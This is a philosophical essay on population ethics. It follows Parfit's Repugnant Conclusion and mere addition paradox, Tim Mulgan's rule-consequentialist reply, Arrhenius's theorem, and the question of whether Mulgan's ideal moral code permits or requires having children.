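# Tim Mulgan's rule consequentialism and the Repugnant Conclusion

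## Parfit's two puzzles and the two kinds of consequentialism

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be. The British philosopher Derek Parfit shaped much of the field with *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which showed that some ordinary beliefs about the value of people's lives lead, in a few steps, to conclusions almost nobody wants to accept. Tim Mulgan, a moral philosopher in the utilitarian tradition, answered Parfit chiefly in "Dissolving the Mere Addition Paradox" (2000) and *Future People* (2006). His answer draws on a separate dispute among consequentialists, who agree that morality is ultimately about making things go well but disagree over whether to judge each act by its own results or by the rules that would have the best results.

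### The Total View and the Repugnant Conclusion

On the Total View, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being. Well-being here means whatever makes a life go well for the person living it. The puzzles arise whether that is pleasure, getting what one wants, or some longer list of goods. Suppose, artificially, that we can put numbers on well-being. Zero is the level below which a life is not worth living, a life at 80 is very good, and a life at 1 is barely worth living. Now compare A, where 1,000 people live at 80, with Z, where 200,000 people live at 1. A contains 80,000 units of well-being and Z contains 200,000, so Z is better on the Total View.

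If *n* people live at level *h*, they have *nh* units between them, so a population at level 1 has a larger total once it has more than *nh* members. For A, that takes 80,001 people. So for any population of people with very good lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit named this claim the Repugnant Conclusion.

In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) illustrated Z with lives that are painless but drab, with nothing in them except "muzak and potatoes". Nobody could actually choose between A and Z because resources are limited, but he did not think this rescued the Total View. We can imagine a great many lives that are barely worth living, and this is all we need to ask which outcome is better.

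Giving up the Total View may not be enough to escape the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit (2016) pointed out in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* that many people hold only the weaker belief that anyone's existence makes the world a little better if that person's life is worth living. If those small contributions add up without limit, they too will eventually outweigh A.

### The mere addition paradox

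Parfit's other puzzle does not even need the belief that extra people make the world better. It compares A with two further outcomes.

| Outcome | People and their level | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at 80 | 80,000 | 80 |
| A+ | 1,000 at 80 and 1,000 at 40 | 120,000 | 60 |
| B | 2,000 at 65 | 130,000 | 65 |

A+ comes from A by mere addition, which means adding people whose lives are worth living without making anyone else worse off. Parfit placed the extra people across an ocean that nobody had yet crossed, so that the inequality would involve no injustice. Anyone who thinks A+ is worse than A must think it would have been better if the second thousand people had never lived, although their lives are well worth living and their existence harms no one. Parfit doubted that many of us could honestly say this. For people who may feel they have no view about such comparisons,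 he described a variant in which the extra people live in torment and wish they had never existed. Everyone agrees that this outcome is worse than A, so it seems we can compare populations of different sizes.

B has the same number of people as A+, so our usual moral principles apply. From A+ to B, the better-off thousand lose 15 units each and the worse-off thousand gain 25 each. B has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality. Anyone who denies that B is better than A+ seems to hold that losses to the better-off matter more than larger gains to people who have much less, and most of us find that hard to accept.

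Yet many people believe that B is worse than A. Everyone in B has a worse life than anyone in A, and B's only advantage is that it has twice as many people. If extra numbers cannot make up for the loss of quality in Z, it is natural to doubt that they can in B, though the loss there is smaller.

These beliefs contradict one another. If A is better than B, and B is better than A+, then A is better than A+. But we said that A+ was not worse than A. The inference assumes that "better than" is transitive, as "taller than" is: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z.

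Parfit rejected the reply that A+ must be worse than A because it is worse than B, which is worse than A. By that reasoning, one could dismiss any of the three beliefs because it conflicts with the other two. To reject the step from A to A+, we must find the addition of people bad before we know where the argument leads. He also considered the objection that the new people were supposed to harm nobody, yet the original thousand are worse off in B. He responded by treating A+ as a past state of the world that never turned into B. We can still ask whether it would have been better if half of its people had never existed, and, separately, whether a change to B would have been an improvement.

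Suppose we give up the belief that B is worse than A. We can then add 2,000 worse-off people to B, level everyone out to reach C, and repeat the process. If each round doubles the population and lowers the level in the same proportion as the step from A to B, then after 21 rounds there are about two billion people living at just over 1. We can reach the original Z more quickly by adding 199,000 people at 0.5 to A, then bringing everyone to 1. The levelling raises the total from 179,500 to 200,000 and removes the inequality. But 1,000 people lose 79 units each so that the others can gain half a unit each, and it is much easier to doubt that this is an improvement. The gradual route is more troubling because no single step is so drastic.

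Repeating the steps requires a further assumption. Each round shows only that the new population is *not worse than* the one before, and Parfit argued that this relation need not be transitive. For example, being a fairly successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor might be no worse than being a slightly more successful writer, yet being the less successful writer is plainly worse than being the more successful one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* observes that we must assume any two populations are fully comparable to get from a chain of such judgements to the claim that Z is better than A. Someone could resist the argument by rejecting that assumption.

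Parfit had a version of the argument that rules out this response. It starts with some number of people at 100. The first step raises them to 101 and adds a million times as many people at 95. The second step puts everyone at 99. The original people gain in the first step, so the addition looks like a positive improvement, and so does the levelling. If every step is an improvement, the transitivity of "better than" is enough to reach Z.

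By 2000 philosophers had proposed several new formulas for ranking populations, all with problems. Ranking by average well-being puts A (80) above A+ (60), which stops the paradox at once. But it implies that if the only person alive is being tortured, it would be better to add millions of people who suffer very slightly less. Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount from each person's well-being before adding up the results. If the amount is 10, A scores 70,000 and Z scores minus 1.8 million. However, adding twenty people at 5 (minus 100) then counts as worse than adding one person at minus 50 (minus 60), so it can be better to create a tormented person than people whose lives are worth living. Other formulas give each extra good life less value as the population grows, so the total value of lives like those in Z never exceeds a limit. The same discount is hard to apply to lives of suffering,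 which do not matter less because there are more of them.

In 1986, Parfit tentatively suggested that losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, could make a change bad even if it brought great net benefits to the people affected. He admitted that this view seemed to him "at times, crazy".

### Why not ask who is harmed?

Parfit's non-identity problem is the main obstacle to the view that an act that harms nobody cannot be wrong. On that view, morality concerns what we do to particular people, and ranking populations at all might be a mistake. *The Non-Identity Problem* (Parfit 1984) begins from the observation that each of us might never have existed. A child conceived some months later would come from a different egg and sperm, and so would be a different child.

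Imagine a pregnant woman whose illness will leave her child with a permanent disability unless she accepts a simple treatment. Another woman is not yet pregnant, but her illness will have the same effect on any child she conceives now. If she waits a few months, she will have a child without the disability. Most people think that the pregnant woman should take the treatment and that the other woman should wait. But only the pregnant woman's child would be better off as a result. If the other woman does not wait, her child cannot complain of having missed a better life, because waiting would have meant that a different child existed instead.

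Large policies raise the same difficulty. Mulgan (2007), in *Understanding Utilitarianism*, adapts a case of Parfit's in which a community builds a nuclear plant to power an indulgent leisure activity and buries the waste. Three centuries later an earthquake releases radiation, and thousands of people die at 40, though their lives are still worth living. Without the plant, different people would have met and had children, so none of the victims would have existed. The community has therefore not made any of them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

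Mulgan rejects theories on which an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. *Rule Consequentialism and Non-identity* (Mulgan 2009) argues that if we cannot compare existing with never existing, such a theory cannot condemn even someone who deliberately creates a child whose life contains nothing but suffering. More careful theories can do better. A passenger kept off a plane because of his race has been wronged even if the plane then crashes, so perhaps we can wrong people without leaving them worse off. Mulgan is willing to assume that some theories of this kind handle the suffering child correctly, and he does not claim to have refuted them. He thinks consequentialists have to show what else their own theory can offer.

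The Total View handles all of these cases because it ranks outcomes by how much well-being they contain, regardless of whose it is. This makes the view harder to give up, even for someone who dislikes its implications.

### Simple and rule consequentialism

Simple consequentialism, which most philosophers call act-consequentialism, is the view that the right act is always the one that produces the best available outcome. Together with the Total View, it implies that anyone who could turn A into Z would be obliged to do so, even though the people in A would lose an enormous amount. It is also very demanding in everyday life, since an averagely well-off person would have to keep giving until another gift would harm them more than it helped anyone else.

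Hooker (2020) explains in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* why nearly all consequentialists, including most simple consequentialists, advise us to live by familiar rules against violence, theft, lying and promise-breaking instead of making decisions by calculating consequences. People lack the necessary information and favour themselves when they calculate, and nobody could trust a neighbour who would steal whenever the calculation seemed to support it. Consequentialists disagree, however, about what makes an act wrong. Suppose your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday, and you truthfully say yes, which annoys your boss and does no good to anyone. Following the rule against lying was sensible, but according to simple consequentialism, telling the truth was wrong if a lie would have had better results.

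Rule consequentialism avoids this odd verdict by using rules to decide which acts are wrong. In the leading version, from Brad Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), an act is wrong if and only if the ideal code forbids it. The ideal code is the set of rules that would have the greatest expected value if "the overwhelming majority of everyone everywhere in each new generation" internalised it. Expected value is measured in well-being, with some priority for the worst off, and includes the burdens of getting people to internalise the code. If several codes tie, the one closest to conventional morality is the ideal one.

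To calculate expected value, we multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. Hooker specifies that only an overwhelming majority accepts the code, since a code that everyone accepted would have no use for rules about punishing offenders. Because the criterion refers to new generations, we picture teaching the code to children who have not yet learned any morality. Otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) points out, a sexist society's attachment to its existing rules would count against replacing them.

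People internalise a rule when they come to accept it through ordinary upbringing and acquire the motives and feelings of guilt that go with it. This is different from complying with the rule. Many people sincerely accept a demanding principle about giving to charity but don't fully live up to it, while others obey a law only because they fear the penalty. Accepting a rule can also have effects before anyone acts on it, such as reassuring neighbours or making those who accept it anxious about failing.

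The difference matters because of David Lyons's old objection that rule consequentialism collapses into simple consequentialism. Stealing sometimes does more good than not stealing, so it seems that we could improve the rule "don't steal" by adding an exception. We can do the same wherever following a rule has worse results than breaking it. The code would then require exactly what simple consequentialism requires, and we might as well replace it with the single rule "always do what has the best results".

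This objection would be very hard to answer if we judged codes only by what would happen if everyone complied with them, but Hooker judges them by what would happen if people accepted them. People who have internalised a rule full of exceptions will often persuade themselves that one of the exceptions applies, and other people, knowing this, will trust them less. A long or demanding code also takes more effort to teach. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a simple code would be worth *n* once people accepted it, and a more demanding code would be worth *n* + 5. But teaching the simple code subtracts 1 and teaching the demanding one subtracts 7, so the simple code is better overall, at *n* − 1 against *n* − 2. At some point, adding further exceptions and sacrifices does more harm than good. The ideal code therefore stops well short of "always do what has the best results",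 and sometimes forbids the act with the best consequences.

I think this reply works, at least for creatures like us. It depends on facts about human psychology, and Mulgan concedes that for beings different enough from us, the ideal code might simply be to maximise the good. He doesn't see this as a problem, because he thinks a morality for human beings should depend on what human beings are like.

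Hooker said almost nothing about future generations, apart from a few brief remarks on having children. But his theory suggests a possible way to avoid Parfit's results that people looking for better formulas had largely overlooked. The Total View only ranks outcomes. "Z is better than A" implies a duty to bring about Z only if we also accept simple consequentialism, which rule consequentialists already reject for other reasons. Mulgan took up the question of whether a consequentialist can avoid Parfit's results without a new formula for ranking populations.

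## Mulgan's answer to the mere addition paradox, and whether the paradox returns

Parfit's three beliefs concern the value of outcomes, not what anyone ought to do: A+ is not worse than A, B is better than A+, and B is worse than A. Before Mulgan, David Boonin-Vail (1996) argued in *Don't stop thinking about tomorrow* that the serious challenge to our moral convictions comes from a variant of the paradox, and that we can resolve this variant. If so, Parfit's own paradox could stay unsolved without causing the moral difficulty it seemed to cause.

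### A paradox about choices

Boonin-Vail's variant replaces each belief about outcomes with one about acts. The new beliefs are that choosing B is worse than choosing A, choosing A+ is not worse than choosing A, and choosing B is better than choosing A+. These look as inconsistent as the originals. But perhaps we really believe only that choosing A+ would be no worse than choosing A *if those were the only options*. Once B is also available, choosing A+ may become worse than choosing A. We can then say without contradiction that A is the best choice of the three, B the next best and A+ the worst.

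In *Acts and Outcomes* (1996), Parfit agreed that the available options can matter in this way and gave simpler examples. If you could save a stranger's arm only by making a great sacrifice, saving it would be admirable, but you may do nothing. If the same sacrifice could save both of the stranger's arms, you may still do nothing, but saving only one would be perverse. Similarly, a woman who can either have a child with a mild disability or have no child may do either. If she could also have the same child without the disability, it would be wrong to have the child with it, but still permissible to have no child.

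Parfit denied that this took away the force of his own paradox. We may be able to believe consistently that choosing B is worse than choosing A, but we still need a reason to believe it. (Nobody is entitled to believe that Queen Victoria had an even number of hairs on her head at her coronation just because nothing tells against it.) The obvious reason is that B is a worse outcome, which is exactly what the paradox puts in doubt. Boonin-Vail took another reason from Jan Narveson, who held that happiness matters because it is good for the people who have it, and that we do nobody a favour by creating happy people. Parfit thought the non-identity problem defeats this view for acts as well as for outcomes. (Others have tried to repair the view. Christopher Meacham describes a person-affecting account which, he argues, solves both the non-identity problem and the mere addition paradox.)

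Boonin-Vail also argued that A must be the safer choice, since the paradox never showed that B is better than A, and A might be better than B. But in Parfit's other version of the argument, the original people gain when the extra people arrive, and in that version the larger population is better.

Parfit concluded that a solution would have to show that choosing B is worse than choosing A even if B is the better outcome. Anyone who rejects simple consequentialism can accept that there are such cases, for example when bringing about the better outcome would violate a moral constraint. But no constraint forbids having more than two children, and Parfit found it hard to see why it would be wrong for us all to have four if the outcome would be better.

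Gustaf Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, thinks this reply begs the question. We could point directly to the facts that everyone in one population has an excellent life and everyone in the other has a life barely worth living. Those facts might give us reason to choose the first when there are only two options, without settling what to do when there are more. This seems right, but it leaves open what sort of moral theory would give those facts this limited role, and rule consequentialism is one candidate.

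### Mulgan's diagnosis

What follows is a reconstruction of Mulgan's answer from his other writings, and not a summary of "Dissolving the Mere Addition Paradox" itself.

In *Understanding Utilitarianism*, Mulgan suggests that people whose intuitions about a case differ may be answering different questions. Someone who says that Z is worse than A may be thinking about which world they would rather live in, which they would choose, or whether people in A would have a duty to turn their world into Z. He thinks the decisive intuition for many philosophers is about actions, namely that no one has a duty to sacrifice themselves and everyone close to them for people who would otherwise never have existed.

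These questions are easy to confuse. In *Two Parfit Puzzles*, Mulgan (2004) first defines the Total View as a ranking of outcomes, then says in the next sentence that the view "must advocate population growth" when this is the best way to increase total happiness. The second claim follows only if we add simple consequentialism.

*Future People* argues more generally that people who consult their intuitions about value are already relying, often without realising it, on some theory of right action. Mulgan therefore thinks it is a mistake to work out what is valuable first and derive a theory of right action from it, as some consequentialists do, or to develop the two theories separately and combine them at the end, as others do.

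Applied to the belief that B is worse than A, the hidden reasoning might go like this. The thousand people in A have no duty to give up 15 units each so that another thousand people can exist. If B were better, they would have that duty. So B is not better. The second step is simple consequentialism, and the conclusion doesn't follow if we reject it. (Even if we accept it, we only learn that B is *no better* than A, not that it is worse.)

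This diagnosis casts doubt on the comparison between A and B. On the Total View, A+ is better than A and B is better than both, so two of Parfit's three beliefs are true. The third, that B is worse than A, is false, which removes the contradiction. But it reflects a true belief about action, that people in A may keep what they have.

But the same suspicion applies to the two beliefs that Mulgan's answer does not reject. He retells a case of Parfit's with two possible futures. In the first, everyone's life is well worth living and the French have the best lives. In the second, a disease makes nearly everyone sterile, French scientists produce only enough of the antidote for France, and all other nations die out. If we find the second future worse, this may be because it lacks so many worthwhile lives, or because we are picturing billions of people left without children. Mulgan points out that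 even someone who ranks outcomes by average well-being, and so has to call the second future better, could think that a good code includes obligations to other people that rule out choosing it. Parfit's A+ is a cleaner case, because nobody loses anything and nobody is choosing. But when we judge that B is better than A+, we might only be thinking that the better-off ought to share.

Mulgan's claim also creates a problem for his own theory, and he recognises the danger of a circle. The code is supposed to determine which projects are permissible, but we can't compare codes until we know which projects are valuable, and that may depend on which are permissible. He hopes to break the circle with an account of valuable ends that does not presuppose a theory of right action. As one reviewer of *Future People* objected, it is hard to see how he can have such an account if nobody can construct theories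 of value and right action separately. Perhaps we should read the claim as being about evidence. Our intuitions about value are contaminated, but we can partly correct for this by asking which of them we would keep if we gave up simple consequentialism. This more modest claim is plausible, and it is enough for the diagnosis of the paradox.

### What someone raised on the ideal code would do

According to Mulgan, people who have learnt the best code feel obligations to particular people and take part in projects that last for generations. In any remotely realistic choice between worlds like A and Z, these commitments would lead them to keep A.

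Mulgan explains in his 2009 paper why the code would have this effect. Children learn morality as a set of duties to particular people within a small circle of relationships, and they naturally carry the same attitudes into choices about who will exist. They also acquire a general disposition to benevolence. But human beings could not internalise a completely impartial code, because it would be impossibly demanding. In unfamiliar cases, we have to ask how someone who had internalised the clearer parts of the code would most naturally respond.

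We can extend this reasoning to A, A+ and B. If people in A could only stay there or move to A+, either choice would be permissible, since nobody has a duty to create the extra people and creating them makes nobody worse off. In A+ the second thousand already exist, and benevolence gives the better-off a strong reason to move to B. If all three options are open from the start, people in A may stay there, but if they create the second thousand, they should not leave them at 40 when B is available. Similarly, Parfit's woman may have no child or have the child without the disability, but she may not have the child with it.

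Parfit wanted a reason to think that choosing B would be *worse* than choosing A, but this reasoning only shows that people may choose A. Choosing B would not be wrong if they were all willing to bear the loss, although duties to family and friends might make it wrong to impose that loss on anyone who objected.

The weaker verdict has an advantage, though. In *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics*, Stewart finds that the paradox persists even if we replace the ranking of outcomes with a choice function, which picks out the acceptable options from any menu. His result assumes Path Independence, which requires that if we choose from each part of a menu and then choose among the options chosen, we get the same result however we split the menu.

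Suppose that A and A+ are both acceptable when they are the only options, that only B is acceptable when the options are A+ and B, and that only A is acceptable when the options are A and B. The result then depends on the order in which we compare them. If we start with A+ and B, we choose B, then reject it for A, so only A is acceptable. If we start with A and B, we choose A, then compare it with A+, and both are acceptable. Now suppose instead that A and B are both acceptable when they are the only options, as they are on the view just described. Then we can say that A and B are acceptable when all three outcomes are available and A+ is not, and every order gives this result. This doesn't refute Stewart's theorem, but it means that a rule consequentialist can deal with these three outcomes.

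### Arrhenius's theorem

It is much harder to deal with four. Turning from outcomes to choices could remove the paradox only if nothing like transitivity holds for permissible choices. Gregory Kavka proposed such a principle: if you may choose X when the alternative is Y, and Y when the alternative is Z, then you may choose X when all three are available. Parfit's disability case is a counterexample. A woman may have a child with a disability when the alternative is no child, and may have no child when the alternative is a child without the disability. But when all three options are available, it is wrong for her to have the child with the disability.

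Arrhenius also rejects Kavka's principle, but he proves that we can recreate the paradox without it. Most of his conditions have the form "if it is wrong to choose X in this situation, it is also wrong to choose Y in this situation". Because each condition applies within a single menu, it doesn't matter that adding options can change what is permissible. There are four:

- *Normative Egalitarian Dominance.* If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, it is wrong to choose the second whenever the first is available.
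- *Normative Non-Anti Egalitarianism.* Compare a perfectly equal population with one of the same size that has inequality and a lower average. If it is wrong to choose the equal population, it is also wrong to choose the unequal one.
- *Normative Dominance Addition.* Compare a population with a larger one that contains the same number of people, all better off, together with any number of extra people whose lives are worth living. If it is wrong to choose the larger population, it is also wrong to choose the original one.
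- *Normative Quality.* There is at least one perfectly equal population with very good lives such that, if it is wrong to choose it, it is also wrong to choose any population whose lives are all barely worth living.

The conditions apply when other things are equal, so we assume the choice involves no broken promises, no great sacrifice by the agent and no questions of desert. Arrhenius adds a requirement he calls Separate Satisfiability, that in any situation the agent has some option that would not be wrong.

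Now imagine a choice between these four populations:

| Option | People and their level | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at 80 | 80,000 | 80 |
| A′+ | 1,000 at 81 and 99,000 at 1 | 180,000 | 1.8 |
| C | 100,000 at 2 | 200,000 | 2 |
| D | 100,000 at 3 | 300,000 | 3 |

C and D are the same size and everyone in D is better off, so Egalitarian Dominance makes C wrong. C is perfectly equal and has a higher average than A′+, so Non-Anti Egalitarianism makes A′+ wrong too. A′+ contains a thousand people who are better off than anyone in A, along with 99,000 people whose lives are worth living. By Dominance Addition, A is also wrong. And if A is wrong then so is D, by Normative Quality, because lives at 3 are barely worth living. Every option is wrong, which violates Separate Satisfiability. (If a thousand people at 80 are not the special population that Normative Quality refers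 to, we can put that population in place of A and adjust the others.)

### Which condition could a rule consequentialist reject?

In an endnote, Arrhenius extends his discussion to rule consequentialism. If our evaluations of outcomes are inconsistent, there is no "best result" to guide our choice of rules. This is a serious problem for anyone who accepts all of Parfit's beliefs about value and hopes that a code of rules will resolve the conflict. A rule consequentialist who accepts the Total View, which ranks D first, then C, then A′+, then A, avoids this problem. Totals can't form a cycle, so we can always compare the results of two codes, at least for finite populations. But a rule consequentialist who takes this view must accept the Repugnant Conclusion as a claim about value.

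But this answers only the endnote. The theorem is about which choices are wrong, so it applies to the code's verdicts no matter how we rank outcomes. Arrhenius does not pursue the matter, and neither he nor Mulgan offers the analysis in the rest of this section.

Mulgan needs A to be permissible. If it is, Dominance Addition implies that A′+ is permissible, and Non-Anti Egalitarianism then implies that C is permissible, which contradicts Egalitarian Dominance. So a rule consequentialist has to reject one of these three. Rejecting Normative Quality instead would mean that A can be wrong while D is permissible, which is the sort of verdict Mulgan's theory was supposed to avoid. Rejecting Separate Satisfiability wouldn't help much either. A code that prohibited every option would make people feel guilty without guiding them, so it is unlikely to have the best results.

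Mulgan does not seem able to avoid the paradox by rejecting Egalitarian Dominance. He discusses Betty, who could have a child in summer or a different, less happy child in winter, and chooses winter on a whim. Mulgan is unsure whether the ideal code would forbid this. If it would not, choosing C over D might be permissible when the two populations consist of different people. But he thinks such a choice is clearly unjustified when the same people would exist either way, and we can stipulate that C and D contain the same people.

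Non-Anti Egalitarianism is easier to resist. C is wrong because everyone in it could have been better off in D. This isn't true of A′+, because the thousand people at 81 would fall to 3. So the availability of D might make C wrong without making A′+ wrong. The drawback is that we would sometimes have to permit an unequal population while condemning an equal one with a higher total.

The most natural condition to reject is Dominance Addition. Arrhenius calls it questionable and admits that a version of Parfit's disability case is a counterexample. If the parents would be happier with a child, having one with a disability makes them better off and adds a worthwhile life. But doing so is wrong if they could have the same child without the disability, while having no child is still not wrong. A rule consequentialist could say something similar about A and A′+. Nobody has to create the extra 99,000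 people, but anyone who does has to treat them properly. It is less clear that treating them properly would require the original thousand to give up almost everything they have so that the others could rise from 1 to 3. If it wouldn't, A′+ is permissible, and Non-Anti Egalitarianism fails instead.

Arrhenius has a further result for people who reject Dominance Addition, which replaces it with two conditions that are much harder to deny. Roughly, it is wrong to add some number of horrible lives when we could add some number of lives worth living, and it is wrong to give one person a tiny benefit when we could give a vast number of people a very large one. No theory that satisfies these two conditions, Egalitarian Dominance, a version of Quality and a weaker egalitarian condition can always leave us a permissible option. Any plausible ideal code would include both new conditions. So a rule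 consequentialist would probably have to reject the weaker egalitarian condition, and it isn't obvious that the reply about C and D would work as well against it.

A more basic worry is whether A is permissible at all. Mulgan's reasons for letting people stay in A are that moving to B or Z would require them to sacrifice a great deal, and that they have obligations to the people around them. Arrhenius's "other things being equal" condition excludes both. Suppose that an outsider with no stake in the result has to decide which of the four populations will exist. Choosing D requires no sacrifice from her, breaks no promise, and produces 220,000 more units of well-being than choosing A. If benevolence is her only remaining guide, and the Total View is correct, it is hard to see why she shouldn't choose D. Mulgan could reply that someone with a normal human upbringing would most naturally choose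 A, where everyone who exists has an excellent life and nobody can complain of having missed out. That may well be true, but it is a guess about psychology, and he would still have to show that a code encouraging this response does more good than one that tells people to choose D in such cases.

Mulgan could also say that the ideal code doesn't have to cover choices like the one between A and D. In the 2009 paper, he holds that rule consequentialism's verdicts apply only to creatures like us, in situations broadly similar to our own, and nobody like us will ever choose between A and D from the outside. But Arrhenius points out that if we add an option in which everyone has a very bad life, choosing it would clearly be wrong, however puzzling the other options are. A rule consequentialist can agree, because any code worth teaching would forbid creating misery for no reason. But then the code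 applies to some choices that no human will ever face, so Mulgan needs to explain why it doesn't apply to the choice between A and D.

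## What Mulgan's moral code says about having children

Hardly anyone will ever choose between whole populations, but most adults decide at some point whether to have a child. In *Future People*, Mulgan (2006) discusses rival theories in the early chapters, sets out rule consequentialism in the fifth and applies it to reproduction in the sixth, before turning to international justice and the limits of the theory. He wants a theory that stays plausible, and not unreasonably demanding, when extended to people who do not yet exist.

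### Three intuitions

Mulgan calls a moral intuition decisive if any acceptable theory has to respect it. Other intuitions only mark out one theory from another, and people can reasonably disagree about them. *Future People* relies on three decisive intuitions:

- *Basic wrongness.* It is wrong to create, for no good reason, a child whose life contains only suffering.
- *Basic collective.* It is wrong for the present generation to make later generations suffer for no good reason.
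- *Basic liberty.* Nobody has an obligation to have children, and nobody has an obligation not to.

Simple consequentialism easily accommodates the intuitions about suffering, since pointless suffering makes an outcome worse. But it gives people almost no liberty to decide whether to have children. Suppose a couple could spend their money on raising a child, which would add 60 units of well-being to the world, or give it to charity. If the donation would add 200 units, they must stay childless, and if it would add 40, they must have the child. They may choose only if the two figures are equal. Mulgan thinks affluent people in rich countries would usually have to stay childless, because they could nearly always do more good by giving the money away.

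This looks like the familiar complaint that consequentialism asks too much, and *Future People* treats it that way. Melinda Roberts, reviewing the book, suggested that the real problem is how the theory adds up well-being. Mulgan now agrees that the emphasis on demands was misleading, and illustrates this with another case. Mary could give her money to a charity for people who already exist, and Martha could use hers to create a new happy person. Both options would increase total well-being equally, but both women spend the money on themselves. Simple consequentialism implies that they have acted equally wrongly. Most of us think Mary is open to criticism in a way that Martha isn't, and a theory that only lowered its demands on both of them would still fail to account for this difference.

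Mulgan argues that contract theories, which derive morality from an agreement people would accept, have the opposite problem. Because of non-identity, they cannot explain what is wrong with making future people suffer. Weinberg, in a review of *Future People*, replies that this is true only of theories that look for a particular victim. A follower of John Rawls can compare how people would fare under different principles, whoever those people turn out to be. A child whose parents broke the better principle can then complain, even though the child would not have existed if they had followed it. Weinberg takes Mulgan's point that distant generations can't make reciprocal agreements more seriously, but thinks we could avoid even this problem by imagining people who choose the rules under which they will both be born and have children. So Mulgan has not ruled out every rival, and the case for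 his theory depends on what it implies about reproduction.

### What if everyone felt free not to?

Hooker's few remarks on having children concern a nephew who refuses to have any. Hooker thinks the test of a moral code is what would happen if everyone *felt free* to refuse. He therefore considers it irrelevant that if everyone did refuse, humanity would die out, which would be a disaster. Plenty of people want children and will have them without being told to, so there is no need to teach anyone that they must.

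This removes one reason for a duty to reproduce, but it doesn't yet show that freedom is best. On any consequentialist view, freedom has a drawback, since some people will use it in ways that produce less well-being. To justify freedom despite this, Mulgan draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that, given what human beings are like, things go better overall when people make the major decisions in their lives for themselves. Having that control may even be part of what makes a life go well. Mulgan adds that we don't know what circumstances the next generation will be in, so it is better to teach them general rules that leave room for judgement than detailed instructions for the problems we expect them to face.

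All this assumes that free people will not have far too many or far too few children. As evidence, Mulgan cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that birth rates fall as women gain education and paid work, and that governments do not need coercion to lower them.

Campbell, Kolk and Mosquera (2022), in *Universal procreation rights and future generations*, point out that childbearing above the replacement level is eventually unsustainable, so one generation's choices can restrict those of later ones. If every couple had three surviving children, the population would grow by half each generation and would be more than 3,000 times as large after twenty generations. Sen's argument makes that outcome unlikely. But it doesn't show that a decline is unlikely, and birth rates in much of the world are now too low to keep populations steady. Hooker's reply works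 over the long run only if "plenty of people" means enough people to produce about two children per couple.

### What a duty to reproduce would have to cost

In an invented society of 100 couples, 70 want two children each and 30 want none. One moral code leaves couples free to choose how many children to have, and the other includes a duty to have two. The reluctant couples' children would have lives worth living, but not as good as those of the other couples' children.

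| Code | Children and their level | Total for the children |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 140 at 60 | 8,400 |
| Duty | 140 at 60 and 60 at 45 | 11,100 |

On the Total View, the duty adds 2,700 units, so freedom is better only if teaching the duty lowers well-being by more than 27 units per couple. This burden includes the effort of teaching, the guilt of people who fail to comply, and the frustration of those who do. If it all fell on the 60 reluctant adults, each would have to lose more than 45 units, enough to take someone from 60 to below 15. The threshold is lower if many people accept the duty without acting on it. If only half of the reluctant couples complied, the duty would add 1,350 units, and a burden of 13.5 units per couple would cancel the gain.

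These figures cover a single generation. In the free society the population shrinks by 30 per cent each generation, whereas under the duty it exactly replaces itself. If both patterns continued for ten generations, the duty would have to reduce each couple's well-being by about 84 units in every generation for the free society to have the higher total. The comparison is artificial because the ideal code could also praise parenthood, or ask people without children to help those who have them, and this might raise the birth rate with a much smaller loss of well-being. Still, the example shows that a rule consequentialist who accepts the Total View can't reject a duty to reproduce just because people would dislike it.

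Weinberg's main objection is that Mulgan repeatedly relies on the high cost of teaching unwelcome rules without measuring it or comparing it with the possible gains. Children raised on a demanding code might find it intuitive, as Mill seems to have thought, and the gains from a code might justify a high teaching cost. Weinberg also finds it unsurprising that a theory fits our intuitions if it rejects counter-intuitive rules as too costly to teach. The philosopher Mary Warnock was more relaxed about this in Times Higher Education's *Horizons of moral duties* (2006). She thought that a bald summary of the theory might look like common sense, but that Mulgan had set out to justify common sense.

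Mulgan's account of evidence makes Weinberg's objection harder to dismiss. He holds that if some community has effectively taught a rule, we know that human beings can learn it. Many societies have taught that having children is a duty, so people can evidently learn this rule. To defend reproductive freedom, Mulgan has to show that the duty did more harm than good, for instance by trapping women in lives they would not have chosen. That seems likely in many of those societies. But they also restricted women in other ways, and separating the effects of the duty from those of the other restrictions would take careful historical work.

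The case for freedom is weakest when humanity's survival is at stake. Hooker holds that the burden of teaching everyone a rule about preventing disasters limits how much that rule can demand. Kaczmarek (2016), in *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up*, argues that no such limit applies to reducing the risk of human extinction. Kaczmarek does not find this alarming, since removing lasting global harms would greatly improve our chances of survival anyway. But if humanity were dying out because too few people wanted children, it would be hard to argue that teaching a duty to have them was too great a burden.

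### Morality for creatures like us

Several reviewers, among them Roberts and Rahul Kumar, objected that *Future People* relies too heavily on controversial claims about what human beings can learn. Mulgan conceded a great deal in his reply, a chapter in the Springer collection *Harming Future Persons*. He granted that even the basic wrongness intuition depends on facts about us. We can imagine creatures so indifferent to future people that trying to teach them any concern would backfire, and the best code for them would not forbid creating a miserable child. Similarly, the best code for creatures who flourished under coercion would permit it.

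Mulgan sees no reason to be troubled, because morality is for creatures like us. Rule consequentialists want to know which code would help a community of human beings to live well together. They have to consider how people would learn a code, since it would be pointless to ask what would happen if people acquired it by magic. The difficulty of teaching a code is then a measure of how well it suits them, not a device for getting rid of awkward rules. Mulgan thinks that if new evidence overturned our view of human nature, we should change our moral views to match.

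This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that moral principles should not depend on such facts at all. It works best for very general features of human life, such as our attachment to particular people. But the number of children people want changes with contraception, wages and the price of housing, and it can change within a generation. If the basic liberty intuition holds only while birth rates stay within a certain range, it is less secure than a decisive intuition should be.

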